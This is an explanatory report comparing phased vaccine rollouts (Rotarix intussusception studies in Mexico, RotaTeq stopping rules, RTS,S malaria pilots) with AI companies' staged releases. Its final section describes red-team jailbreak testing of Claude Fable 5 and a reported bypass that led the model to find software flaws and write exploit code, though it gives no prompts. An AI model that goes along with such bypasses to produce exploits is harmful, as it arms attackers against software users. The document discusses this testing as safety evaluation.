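These results were reassuring, but even trials this large could miss a rare side effect. In the Rotarix trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 2.91 fewer cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants to 2.18 more, which did not rule out RotaShield's rate of one extra case per 10,000. At that rate, the vaccinated group would have had only about three extra cases, which chance could have hidden. At the rate researchers later found in Mexico, it would have had fewer than one extra case.

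The trials showed that a large risk was unlikely but did not rule out a small one, so regulators required more safety studies once the vaccines were in general use.

### Searching Mexico's hospitals

The first figures from ordinary use came from passive reports. By December 2008 GSK had distributed about 32 million doses of Rotarix, mostly in Latin America, and knew of 161 cases of intussusception after vaccination. The count was generally below the number expected by chance, but WHO's vaccine safety committee thought many cases had probably gone unreported. The committee was confident that the new vaccines did not carry a risk like RotaShield's, but it could not rule out a much smaller one.

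Mexico's passive surveillance system recorded very few adverse events. *Immunization against rotavirus with monovalent oral vaccine in Mexico* (Reyna Figueroa, Vidal Vázquez and López Collada, 2011) reports 2.9 adverse events of any kind per million doses distributed in 2008 and 2009, or about 22 events from 7.7 million doses. Those doses were enough for about 3.8 million infants. At the rate that active surveillance later found, the vaccine would have caused about 75 cases of intussusception among them. Some doses may have gone unused, but the passive system must still have missed most of the cases.

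Two studies that actively searched for cases found the risk of intussusception. *Intussusception Risk and Health Benefits of Rotavirus Vaccination in Mexico and Brazil* (Patel, Richardson López-Collada and colleagues, 2011) covered 16 hospitals in Mexico and 53 in Brazil. It enrolled 615 infants with intussusception and 2,050 healthy infants of the same age from the same neighbourhoods, and checked their vaccination dates against cards and clinic records. In Mexico, the risk was about five times the usual level in the week after the first dose, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 51,000 infants.

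*Postmarketing Surveillance of Intussusception Following Mass Introduction of the Attenuated Human Rotavirus* (Velázquez, Colindres and colleagues, 2012) describes a larger search, sponsored by GSK, at the 221 hospitals of IMSS, the social security institute. The researchers recorded 753 episodes of intussusception between January 2008 and October 2010 and estimated a somewhat higher risk, at 3 to 4 extra cases per 100,000 infants.

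In Brazil, by contrast, Patel and colleagues found no significant increase after the first dose and a roughly twofold increase after the second. One proposed explanation is that Brazil gave infants oral polio vaccine at the same visit, while Mexico gave the injected kind. The oral vaccine weakens the response to a first dose of rotavirus vaccine. A later study in seven African countries found no significant increase after either dose, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*. The side effect, like the benefit, can vary between populations.

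Neither search took place during Mexico's phased introduction. Velázquez and colleagues began theirs eight months after the national launch of May 2007. Patel and colleagues used data from August 2008 to August 2010, according to NEJM Clinician. The first official consequence came four and a half years after the first Mexican municipalities started vaccinating. On 22 September 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added the Mexican findings to the Rotarix label, according to CDC's *Statement Regarding Rotarix® and RotaTeq® Rotavirus Vaccines and Intussusception*.

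### How a self-controlled case series works

Of the 753 episodes at the IMSS hospitals, 701 were in vaccinated infants. This does not by itself show that the vaccine caused them, because nearly every infant in Mexico was vaccinated by then, so most infants with any illness would have been vaccinated. The few unvaccinated infants were a poor comparison group, since their families may have differed from the rest in other ways.

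Both teams therefore used a self-controlled case series, a method that compares each sick infant with the same infant at other times. Statisticians devised it to study side effects of vaccines. It has four steps:

1. Find infants who had intussusception, and establish the date it began and the date of each vaccine dose.
2. Choose a period over which to observe each infant, and mark the days when the vaccine might plausibly raise the risk, such as days 1 to 7 after a dose. These days are the risk window, and the remaining days serve as the comparison.
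3. Count the cases that began inside the window and the cases that began outside it.
4. Divide each count by the number of days in which those cases could have occurred, and compare the two rates.

The result is the relative incidence:

relative incidence = (cases in window ÷ days in window) ÷ (cases outside ÷ days outside)

Suppose researchers find 100 infants with intussusception and observe each for 210 days, 7 of which fall in the risk window (these numbers are also invented). If the vaccine has no effect, about 3 of the 100 cases should begin in the window, because it covers a thirtieth of the time. If 15 do, the relative incidence is (15 ÷ 7) ÷ (85 ÷ 203), or about 5.1.

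Factors that stay the same throughout, such as an infant's genes or family income, cancel out because they affect both periods equally. Researchers still have to adjust for age, because intussusception is more common at some ages than others.

The method depends on knowing when the exposure and the illness occurred. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a guide to studies of this type, explains that it suits a sudden illness with a clear start date and an exposure whose effect soon passes. Rotavirus vaccination fits well because clinics record the date of each dose and a baby with a blocked bowel usually reaches hospital quickly. If an illness developed over years, researchers could not tell which cases belonged in the window after the dose.

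The length of the window matters too, as the results from the IMSS hospitals show:

| Time after vaccination | Relative incidence after first dose (confidence interval) | After second dose (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days | 6.49 (4.17 to 10.09) | 1.29 (0.80 to 2.11) |
| Within 31 days | 1.75 (1.24 to 2.48) | 1.06 (0.75 to 1.48) |

A strong effect that lasts one week looks weak when measured over a month, because the month includes more than three weeks in which the vaccine raised the risk little. Researchers who had looked only at the whole first year of life might have found no increase.

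The increase over the month is smaller than the first week's rate would predict. If the rate had been 6.49 times normal for a week and normal afterwards, the average over 31 days would have been about 2.2 times normal, rather than 1.75. The difference could be chance. Alternatively, the vaccine may have brought forward some cases that would have happened a few weeks later anyway, in which case the true number of extra cases is smaller than the estimates. Velázquez and colleagues left open whether vaccination changes the total number of cases. The evidence on RotaShield suggests that it did more than bring cases forward, because more than 21 days after a dose, vaccinated infants had the same risk as unvaccinated ones, with no dip to offset the earlier rise.

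The method has other weaknesses. If doctors are more likely to diagnose or record intussusception when they know an infant has just been vaccinated, the count of cases in the window will be too high. Active surveillance reduces this problem. An infant who has had intussusception may also miss a later dose, which distorts the comparison unless researchers allow for it. Finally, the method yields only a ratio. To convert "five times the usual risk" into "one infant in 51,000", researchers also need to know how common the condition is and how many infants received the vaccine.

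Patel and colleagues checked their case-series result with a case-control study, which compares infants with one another and so has different weaknesses. In Mexico, the case series gave a relative incidence of 5.3 for the week after the first dose, and the case-control study gave an odds ratio of 5.8. This close agreement makes it unlikely that a flaw in either method produced the result.

A self-controlled case series needs no unvaccinated group, so Mexico could measure this side effect without holding the vaccine back from some states. It did need a large number of vaccinated infants and hospitals that were looking for cases.

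### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Patel and colleagues estimated that Rotarix caused 96 extra cases of intussusception and 5 deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil together. They estimated that it prevented about 80,000 hospital stays and 1,300 deaths from diarrhoea. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* gives the figures by country, for one year's births followed to the age of five:

| Outcome | Mexico | Brazil |
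|---|---|---|
| Extra hospital stays for intussusception | 41 | 55 |
| Extra deaths from intussusception | 2 | 3 |
| Rotavirus hospital stays prevented | 11,551 | 69,572 |
| Rotavirus deaths prevented | 663 | 640 |

The benefits are model estimates, and the fall in Mexico's diarrhoea deaths had other causes besides the vaccine. But even if the vaccine prevented only half as many deaths in Mexico as estimated, and the risk of intussusception was twice as high, it would still have saved about 80 infants for each one it killed.

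In *Potential Intussusception Risk Versus Health Benefits From Rotavirus Vaccination in Latin America*, Desai, Parashar and colleagues (2012) tested the balance of risks and benefits more thoroughly for the 14 Latin American countries then using a rotavirus vaccine. They ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about both. In all but one, the vaccine prevented at least 100 deaths for each death it caused.

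Whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks depends on the country as well as the vaccine. In the United States, rotavirus killed only about 20 to 40 children a year, and doctors could prevent most severe complications by replacing fluids. This was one reason American advisers stopped recommending RotaShield, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. If Rotarix had carried the same risk as RotaShield, it would have caused about 200 cases of intussusception and 10 deaths in a Mexican birth cohort of two million, but still prevented several hundred deaths. A Mexican safety test with a threshold based on the American decision could have halted a vaccine that prevented far more deaths than it caused.

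### Could the first phase have shown the risk?

Mexico's first phase had enough vaccine for about 35,000 to 78,500 infants, depending on which count of doses is right. The expected number of extra cases is the number of infants multiplied by the risk. The table compares the risk later found in Mexico with RotaShield's, and gives the chance that the vaccine would have caused no cases.

| Infants vaccinated | Extra cases at 1 in 51,000 | Chance of none | Extra cases at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of none |
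|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 0.7 | 50% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 78,500 | 1.5 | 21% | 7.9 | under 0.1% |
| 153,000 | 3.0 | 5% | 15.3 | under 0.1% |
| 2,000,000 | 39 | under 0.1% | 200 | under 0.1% |

At Mexico's actual rate, the vaccine probably caused no more than one or two cases in the first phase, and quite possibly none.

One or two cases caused by the vaccine would have been very hard to notice, because intussusception also occurs without it. *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Models Used for Rotavirus Vaccination* lists 1,215 background cases in a Mexican birth cohort and 41 caused by vaccination. At that background rate, the infants in the first phase would have had about 20 to 50 cases from other causes in their first year. That number normally varies from year to year by more than the one or two cases the vaccine would have added.

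Counting only cases in the week after the first dose makes the side effect easier to detect, but the first phase would probably still have missed it. If the vaccine makes the risk 5.3 times as high, it adds 4.3 cases for each one that would have occurred in that week anyway. On the larger estimate of the phase's size, there would have been about 1.5 extra cases and 0.4 background cases, or about two in total. Three or more cases would have been a serious warning, since a harmless vaccine would have less than a 1% chance of being followed by that many. But even if doctors had diagnosed and reported every case, the chance of seeing three or more was only about 30%.

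A risk like RotaShield's would have been much easier to see. Four to eight extra cases in the days after a first dose, when fewer than one would normally occur, would have alarmed anyone counting. However, Mexico was not actively searching for intussusception during the first phase. The infants lived in more than 20,000 small localities, many far from a hospital, so some cases would have gone undiagnosed. Officials would have had to set up surveillance there beforehand to find the rest.

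Suppose they had done so and found no cases. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates how high the risk could still have been. If no event occurs among n people, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and a higher risk would make it even less likely that all n escape.

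If no cases had appeared among 35,000 infants, the risk could still have been as high as about one in 11,700, or one in 26,000 if none had appeared among 78,500. A first phase with no cases would therefore have been good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's, but it would not have ruled out the smaller risk that Rotarix turned out to have.

The same rule implies that Mexico's first phase would have needed to vaccinate about 153,000 infants (3 × 51,000) for a 95% chance of even one extra case at a risk of one in 51,000. This is about twice the larger estimate of the first phase's size and more than four times the smaller one. It is also a minimum, because a single case would not show that the vaccine was responsible.

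A phase of half a million infants would have been more useful. It would have produced about ten extra cases in the risk week, on top of about two from other causes, and a good surveillance system would probably have detected the increase. Even that many infants is not always enough. *Rotavirus Vaccines — Balancing Intussusception Risks and Health Benefits* (Glass and Parashar, 2014) compares two American studies of RotaTeq with about half a million infants each. One found a significant increase in intussusception of about 1.5 cases per 100,000 infants, based on 8 cases, and the other found none, based on 4. Glass and Parashar point out that it took more than seven years to document the risk in the United States.

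Half a million infants is about a quarter of Mexico's birth cohort. If officials had withheld the vaccine from the other three quarters for a year to wait for such evidence, up to 500 more children would have died of rotavirus, based on the estimate that the vaccine prevents 663 deaths per cohort. Mexico would have learned about a side effect that kills about two infants a year. The delay would have been worth it only if there was a real chance of a much greater danger, and the earlier trials had already shown that this was unlikely.

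Some countries did look for the side effect during a phased introduction. India monitored infants for intussusception in the first three states to receive Rotavac, an Indian vaccine whose trials had been too small to assess the risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports no increase in intussusception within 21 days of any dose.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that harms a small share of its users at random. If one user in 51,000 were seriously harmed, a limited release to 10,000 people would have about an 82% chance of producing no such case. A first stage with no cases would therefore be weak evidence that a release to a hundred million people was safe, and about 2,000 of those people would be seriously harmed.

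### Pig virus DNA in the vaccine

People knew to look for intussusception, but nobody expected Rotarix to contain DNA from porcine circovirus type 1, a virus that infects pigs. *Serologic response to porcine circovirus type 1 (PCV1) in infants vaccinated* reports that an independent academic team found the DNA in January 2010 while trying out a new, highly sensitive method of detecting viruses.

On 22 March the FDA advised doctors to suspend use of Rotarix, although it had no evidence of harm. *A Multi-Center, Qualitative Assessment of Pediatrician and Maternal Perspectives on Rotavirus Vaccines* describes how the FDA reported in May that RotaTeq also contained circovirus material. The contamination probably came from trypsin, a pig enzyme that the manufacturers had used to grow the cells in which they made the vaccines. *Porcine circovirus type 1 was undetected in vaccine but could be cultured*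 reports that Rotarix contained infectious virus, whereas RotaTeq contained only fragments of genetic material.

The virus does not appear to make people ill. Laboratories have found its DNA in 5% of stool samples from American adults, probably because those adults had eaten pork. The FDA decided that doctors could keep using both vaccines, as its *Update on Rotavirus Vaccine* (2010) explains. The European Medicines Agency reached the same conclusion about Rotarix in *Questions and answers on the review of Rotarix (rotavirus vaccine, live)* (2010), and approved GSK's plan to remove the virus from its manufacturing process.

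By then GSK had distributed about 68 million doses, and the virus may have been in the vaccine from the beginning. If so, it was in the doses given in the 63,225-infant trial and in Mexico's first phase. Monitoring infants for side effects would not have revealed it, no matter how many were monitored, because it caused no symptoms. Finding it required a suitable laboratory test and a few doses of vaccine, and the people who ran that test worked for neither the manufacturer nor a health ministry.

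## Did any vaccine programme wait for results before expanding?

Mexico did not wait for results before it opened rotavirus vaccination to the whole country in May 2007. The first study of the programme's effects was published about two years later. Rotavirus vaccines did have to pass real checks, in the safety trials before licensing and in WHO's advice on which parts of the world should use them. The closest example of waiting for results before expanding was the later rollout of a malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi.

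### Mexico's dates

| Date | Event | Months from national launch |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Vaccination starts in 489 municipalities | −15 |
| November 2006 | IMSS, the social security institute, starts vaccinating insured families | −6 |
| May 2007 | Vaccination opens to young infants everywhere | 0 |
| January 2008 | Researchers start searching IMSS hospitals for intussusception | 8 |
| July 2009 | First paper on deaths from diarrhoea | 26 |
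| January 2010 | Paper comparing deaths in 2008 with earlier years | 32 |
| September 2010 | US regulators add the Mexican safety findings to the Rotarix label | 40 |
| 2011 | Full study of intussusception in Mexico and Brazil | at least 44 |

All the published evidence that the programme worked came after its last expansion, so it could not have prompted any of the expansions. Officials might have seen unpublished figures earlier, but the published accounts contain no mention of a review of results before May 2007. Esparza-Aguilar and colleagues, who worked at the health ministry, did not submit their paper on deaths until September 2008.

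Three of the same researchers later helped write a ten-year history of the programme, *Impacto poblacional a 10 años de la vacunación contra rotavirus en México* (Richardson-López Collada, Bautista-Márquez and colleagues, 2020). They and their co-authors write that the National Vaccination Council chose to introduce the vaccine because winter peaks in diarrhoea deaths had stopped shrinking consistently. They describe the three steps without mentioning any check between them. The ministry had also committed to the vaccine early, since Braine's *Rotavirus vaccine introduction in Mexico sets precedent* reported a year before the first step that it was already adding Rotarix to its infant programme.

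A review would have had little data to work with anyway. By Richardson-López Collada and colleagues' figures, the first step covered only 2% to 3% of infants, while IMSS vaccinates about 45% of the country's children. The first large expansion was therefore the one through IMSS in November 2006, nine months after the first step began. The infants in the first step had not yet lived through a whole rotavirus season. They had by May 2007, when the vaccine became available to the remaining half or so of the country's infants.

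The safety findings did not change the programme much either. Mexico replaced Rotarix with RotaTeq in 2011, soon after the label change, but Richardson-López Collada and colleagues attribute the switch to the price of a full course and to better cold storage, which made a three-dose vaccine practical. Nicaragua began vaccinating nationwide, so it had no later stage to delay.

### Stopping rules in the RotaTeq trial

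Merck's trial of RotaTeq, known as REST, had a full gate. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, explain the gate in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008). But the US regulator's advisory committee had unanimously approved its rules in May 2000, before the trial began in January 2001.

Whenever a trial site reported a possible case of intussusception, a committee ruled on the diagnosis without knowing whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. Confirmed cases went to an independent safety board, which looked up what the infant had received and plotted the running totals on two charts with limits already drawn on them. If the vaccine group's total reached a limit, the board could recommend stopping the trial.

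One chart covered the 42 days after any dose. The two groups were the same size, so if the vaccine was harmless, each new case was equally likely to come from either group. The limit was the point where the split became uneven enough to put the entire 95% confidence interval for the relative risk above 1. An exact calculation puts the earliest such point at six cases in the vaccine group and none in the other. A harmless vaccine would produce that split 1.6% of the time, which is below the 2.5% cut-off, but would produce a split of five to none 3.1% of the time.

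The other chart was more sensitive to a danger like RotaShield's, which was greatest in the first week. It compared the vaccine group's cases in the 7 days after each of three doses (21 days in all) with the placebo group's cases over the full follow-up, which the designers took as 102 days. If the vaccine was harmless, about 17% of these cases, or 21 ÷ (21 + 102), should fall in the vaccine group's 21 days. Three cases in those 21 days and none in the placebo group would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time (0.17³), so three cases could have been enough to stop the trial of 70,000 infants.

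To pass, the trial had to stay within these limits, and the upper bound of the final confidence interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or lower. This was stricter than it may sound, because Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants, and with eight cases the vaccine could pass only if no more than four were in the vaccine group. The trial did not meet this test at 60,000 infants, so its rules required Merck to enrol another 10,000. The board judged the test met when the database held 69,274 infants, according to *Robustness of the healthcare utilization results*.

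Heyse and colleagues checked the rules by simulating the trial 10,000 times for each level of risk. The trial had a 6% chance of being stopped by mistake if the vaccine was harmless, and an 85% to 91% chance of being stopped if it was as risky as RotaShield, depending on the estimate of RotaShield's risk. The designers could choose limits this well because RotaShield had shown them which harm to look for and when it would appear.

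Like the Rotarix trial, REST was too small to detect a risk as low as the one researchers later found in Mexico. Two of the post-licensing studies, with about 44,000 and 90,000 infants, also had limits set in advance, but reaching a limit would only alert the investigators while vaccination continued elsewhere.

### WHO's regional recommendation

WHO waited for evidence from poorer countries before recommending rotavirus vaccines for most of the world. In 2005 it recommended them for the Americas and Europe, where trials had shown that they worked, according to PATH's *WHO recommends global use of rotavirus vaccines*. That recommendation covered Mexico and Nicaragua but not Africa and Asia, which had more than 85% of the world's rotavirus deaths.

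There were good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to poorer countries. Varghese, Kang and Steele (2022) point out in *Understanding Rotavirus Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness in Countries with High Child Mortality* that oral polio and cholera vaccines had performed poorly in such countries. Natural infection also protected children less well in some places. In an Indian study, two infections gave only 57% protection against later severe illness and three gave 79%, whereas two had fully protected the Mexican infants. A vaccine that imitates infection could therefore be expected to protect children less well in those places too.

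GSK and its partners then tested Rotarix in more than 4,900 infants in South Africa and Malawi. It prevented 61% of severe rotavirus illness in the first year of life, and WHO extended its recommendation to every country in June 2009. PATH's *New data on rotavirus vaccine from Mexico and Africa show lifesaving impact* (2010) lists the fall in Mexican deaths among the findings that informed WHO's decision. The Mexican evidence came too late to guide Mexico's own expansion, but it helped other countries decide whether to introduce the vaccine.

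WHO's condition was looser than REST's. As worded in the *Rotavirus Vaccine Information Pack*, the earlier recommendation covered places with efficacy data but set no minimum efficacy. That may have been fortunate, because a minimum of 70% would have admitted South Africa, where efficacy was 77%, and excluded Malawi, where it was 49%. Yet Varghese and colleagues report that the vaccine prevented 8.4 severe cases per 100 vaccinated infants in Malawi and 2.5 in South Africa.

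### The malaria vaccine pilots

India and Vietnam came closer than Mexico to waiting for results before expanding their rotavirus programmes. Both monitored intussusception in the first areas to receive a vaccine. Vietnam had particular reason for caution because an earlier study in Ho Chi Minh City had found 287 cases a year per 100,000 infants, against a global average of 74, according to *Intussusception and Other Adverse Event Surveillance after Pilot Introduction of Rotavirus Vaccine*. But it is unclear whether either country made expansion depend on the results.

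There is no such doubt about the malaria vaccine RTS,S. GSK's main trial enrolled 15,459 children in seven African countries, and four doses cut malaria cases by 39% over four years among those who started at 5 to 17 months old. But in the same age group, there were 21 cases of meningitis among about 5,950 vaccinated children and 1 among about 2,970 in the comparison group. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also about twice as common in vaccinated children. When researchers combined this group with younger infants, they found about twice as many deaths among vaccinated girls as among girls who had received a different vaccine.

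These patterns may have been due to chance. The cases did not cluster soon after vaccination, earlier trials had not shown the same problems, and the comparison group had unusually few cases of meningitis. But if the meningitis result was real, the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 310 children vaccinated, while models predicted it would save one life for every 200. European regulators gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015, and in October WHO's advisers asked for pilots before any wider use.

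*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how health ministries divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each and randomly assigned them to start vaccinating in 2019 or to wait. A community representative in each country drew the final allocation from a list of options that balanced the two groups for malaria, vaccination rates and health facilities. This made the areas that waited a fair comparison group. In Mexico, early and late areas were hard to compare because the country had picked its first municipalities by need.

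The ministries gave the first doses in Malawi on 23 April 2019. Nearly three weeks earlier, WHO's immunization advisers had endorsed written rules for using the results, as WHO's *Highlights from the Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts* (2019) records. WHO's *Proposed Framework for Policy Decision on RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine* (2019) sets out three possible outcomes:

| Decision | Conditions |
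|---|---|
| Recommend wider use | The three safety concerns are resolved, and trends in severe malaria or in deaths are consistent with a benefit |
| Do not recommend | There is a clear safety risk that the benefits do not justify, or something that could badly damage trust in vaccination |
| Postpone until the pilots end | There is significant uncertainty about safety, or much less effect on hospital admissions for malaria than expected |

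WHO's working group also calculated that 24 months of data would be enough for the safety questions, although the pilots would collect data for 46 months in each country. If the vaccine did not cause meningitis, for example, the pilots would by then have an 80% chance of ruling out a threefold increase. The group did not require high coverage, proof of fewer deaths or an answer on the value of the fourth dose, all of which WHO could consider later. It argued that a vaccine that might save lives should not be delayed longer than the safety questions required. An early decision date would also help the manufacturer and funders plan ahead.

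By 30 April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose. Asante and colleagues compared the areas with a double ratio, which corrects for differences that existed anyway:

ratio = (events in eligible ages ÷ events in other ages, vaccinating areas) ÷ (the same, waiting areas)

Deaths show why the correction matters. Among children old enough for a first dose, there were 2,386 deaths in the vaccinating areas and 2,362 in the waiting areas, as if the vaccine had done nothing. But in age groups that could not have received it, the vaccinating areas also had more deaths, 4,419 against 4,031. The double ratio is (2,386 ÷ 4,419) ÷ (2,362 ÷ 4,031), or 0.92, close to the 0.93 that the researchers obtained by combining separate estimates for each country. Their main results were:

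| Outcome | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Hospital admission with meningitis | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) |
| Hospital admission with cerebral malaria | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) |
| Effect on girls' deaths relative to boys' | 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21) |
| Hospital admission with severe malaria | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.95) |
| Deaths from all causes except injury | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |

The safety rows cover children old enough for at least one dose, and the last two rows cover those old enough for three doses. WHO's advisers reviewed these findings on 6 October 2021. The same day, WHO recommended the vaccine for children in all areas with moderate to high malaria transmission.

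The requirement to wait for results worked, but it left room for judgment. The results on meningitis and girls' deaths were inconsistent with the dangers seen in the trial, but Asante and colleagues acknowledge that the result on cerebral malaria was still consistent with the danger seen there. Only about three quarters of eligible children had received a first dose, so a doubling of risk among vaccinated children would have raised the rate across an area by about 75% at most, and the confidence interval included increases of up to 74%. Some children in the waiting areas also got the vaccine, which would reduce the measured difference further. A strict reader of the rules could have called this "significant uncertainty" and postponed the decision. WHO's advisers were probably right not to, because severe malaria as a whole had fallen by about a third, and the rules allowed them to accept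 a risk if the benefits outweighed it.

Waiting did harm here too. In the areas that waited for the vaccine, 1,631 children old enough for three doses died, and a 9% reduction would have prevented about 150 of those deaths. The harm outside the pilot areas is harder to estimate. WHO's working group thought WHO might have recommended the vaccine in 2016 if the trial had not raised the safety concerns, so the requirement to wait for pilot results may have delayed the recommendation by about five years. More than half of that time went on preparing the pilots, before any child in them was vaccinated. But vaccine was so scarce in 2021 that forecasters expected shortages for another four to six years, so even with an earlier recommendation, it would not have reached every child who needed it.

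### What waiting would have cost Mexico

Suppose Mexico had treated its rare side effect as a reason to wait, and had held back national vaccination from May 2007 until the label change of September 2010. In 2008, 675 fewer young children died of diarrhoea than in a typical year before the vaccine. Over 40 months, that rate gives:

675 × (40 ÷ 12) = 2,250 deaths

Intussusception caused by the vaccine killed about two Mexican infants a year, or about seven over the same period.

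Not all of the 675 can be attributed to the vaccine. Richardson-López Collada and colleagues estimate that it prevented even more deaths, about 970 a year over the following decade, partly because they believe the earlier decline in deaths had stopped between 2003 and 2006. The ministry's counts do not support this, since deaths fell from 1,999 in 2003 to 1,483 in 2006. Their better argument is that deaths from birth defects barely changed after the launch while diarrhoea deaths halved. This makes it unlikely that a change in record-keeping or in child health generally explains the fall, but it does not rule out cleaner water or better treatment for diarrhoea.

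If the earlier decline had continued, Mexico would have had roughly 190 to 400 more diarrhoea deaths in 2008 than it did. At that rate, the 40-month wait would have led to about 640 to 1,340 more deaths. Families insured by IMSS could have kept getting the vaccine during the wait, which lowers the estimate. But the share of infants fully vaccinated rose from about 61% in 2008 to 90% in 2009, so the vaccine probably prevented more deaths in later years than in 2008. Even if continued vaccination at IMSS halved the lowest estimate, the wait would have led to about 320 deaths while avoiding about seven.

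A better-designed gate would have led to fewer deaths. IMSS vaccinates about 900,000 infants a year, enough to detect the side effect if hospitals search for cases from the start. Mexico could have monitored those infants for a year before vaccinating the rest. At 663 deaths prevented per birth cohort, withholding the vaccine from the other 55% would still have led to about 365 deaths, and probably more, because uninsured families tended to be poorer.

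A gate is worth its delay only if the harm it could reveal is large compared with the benefit it withholds. As a rough rule:

chance of a serious hidden harm × deaths avoided by waiting > deaths caused by waiting

Waiting a year would have meant 365 more deaths. If Mexico had put the chance of such a harm at one in ten, the wait would have made sense only if the harm would otherwise have killed more than 3,650 children. A vaccine as risky as RotaShield would have killed about 10 children a year.

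Monitoring also reduces the number of deaths that waiting can prevent. A country that monitors a vaccine while expanding its use can stop when it finds a problem, so waiting prevents only the harm that would have occurred between the expansion and the discovery. That period can be short for a harm such as intussusception. The United States suspended RotaShield less than a year after licensing it. Mexico would have gained more from starting active surveillance in 2006 than from delaying the vaccine.

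The case for waiting was stronger with RTS,S because the trial results had already given a specific reason to fear a harm about as common as the benefit. Requiring results before expansion is also more valuable when a harm would continue after the product was withdrawn, because finding it later would not be enough to stop it.

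## How have AI companies staged their releases?

AI companies have given a few users early access to some of their most powerful models, and in 2026 the US government began to influence who those users were and when everyone else got access. Access widened when a company or an official judged the safeguards good enough. The developer did not announce beforehand, in any of the main cases, what test result would be enough to widen access.

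The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes between February and November 2019. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to produce disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that the company staged the release to give "people time to assess the properties of these models". Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions with outside researchers. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that readers found the model's text convincing and people could retrain it to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI had not said how much misuse would stop the next release, and it could not have taken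 back a version that turned out badly because it published the weights each time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better than its predecessors at attacking software. In one experiment, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The software developer Simon Willison quoted these results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He thought the company's caution was warranted, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity.

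On 7 April Anthropic announced it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, whose members often maintain widely used software for little or no pay.

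Anthropic chose these users for what they could repair. That suited the stage's purpose, but it meant the first users, like the infants in Mexico's first step, had little in common with those who would come later.

Wider access to Mythos depended on better safeguards, though Anthropic did not set a standard they had to meet. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. On 2 June it extended Mythos access to more organisations, which RUSI describes as partly an attempt to make amends with Europeans.

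### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order that offered the government a stage of its own. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out an arrangement with several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
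3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who receive the model next.

The 30 days come before the limited release to trusted partners. News reports often described them as 30 days before public release, which makes the process sound shorter than it could be. RUSI calls the arrangement a "preview of the preview".

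Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or required government approval. It therefore lacks two parts of an evaluation gate: a pass mark for release and a required consequence for a bad result. It does have a measure and a named decision-maker, but the decision-maker decides only whether a model is covered.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. It did not yet exist when Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models.

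### Fable 5 is withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

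The testers were looking for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks many. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that people would find some jailbreaks. To leave a safety margin, it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that, by the company's figures, the system handed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

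On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department. The order required it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration feared that hostile actors could use such a bypass to misuse the models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern.

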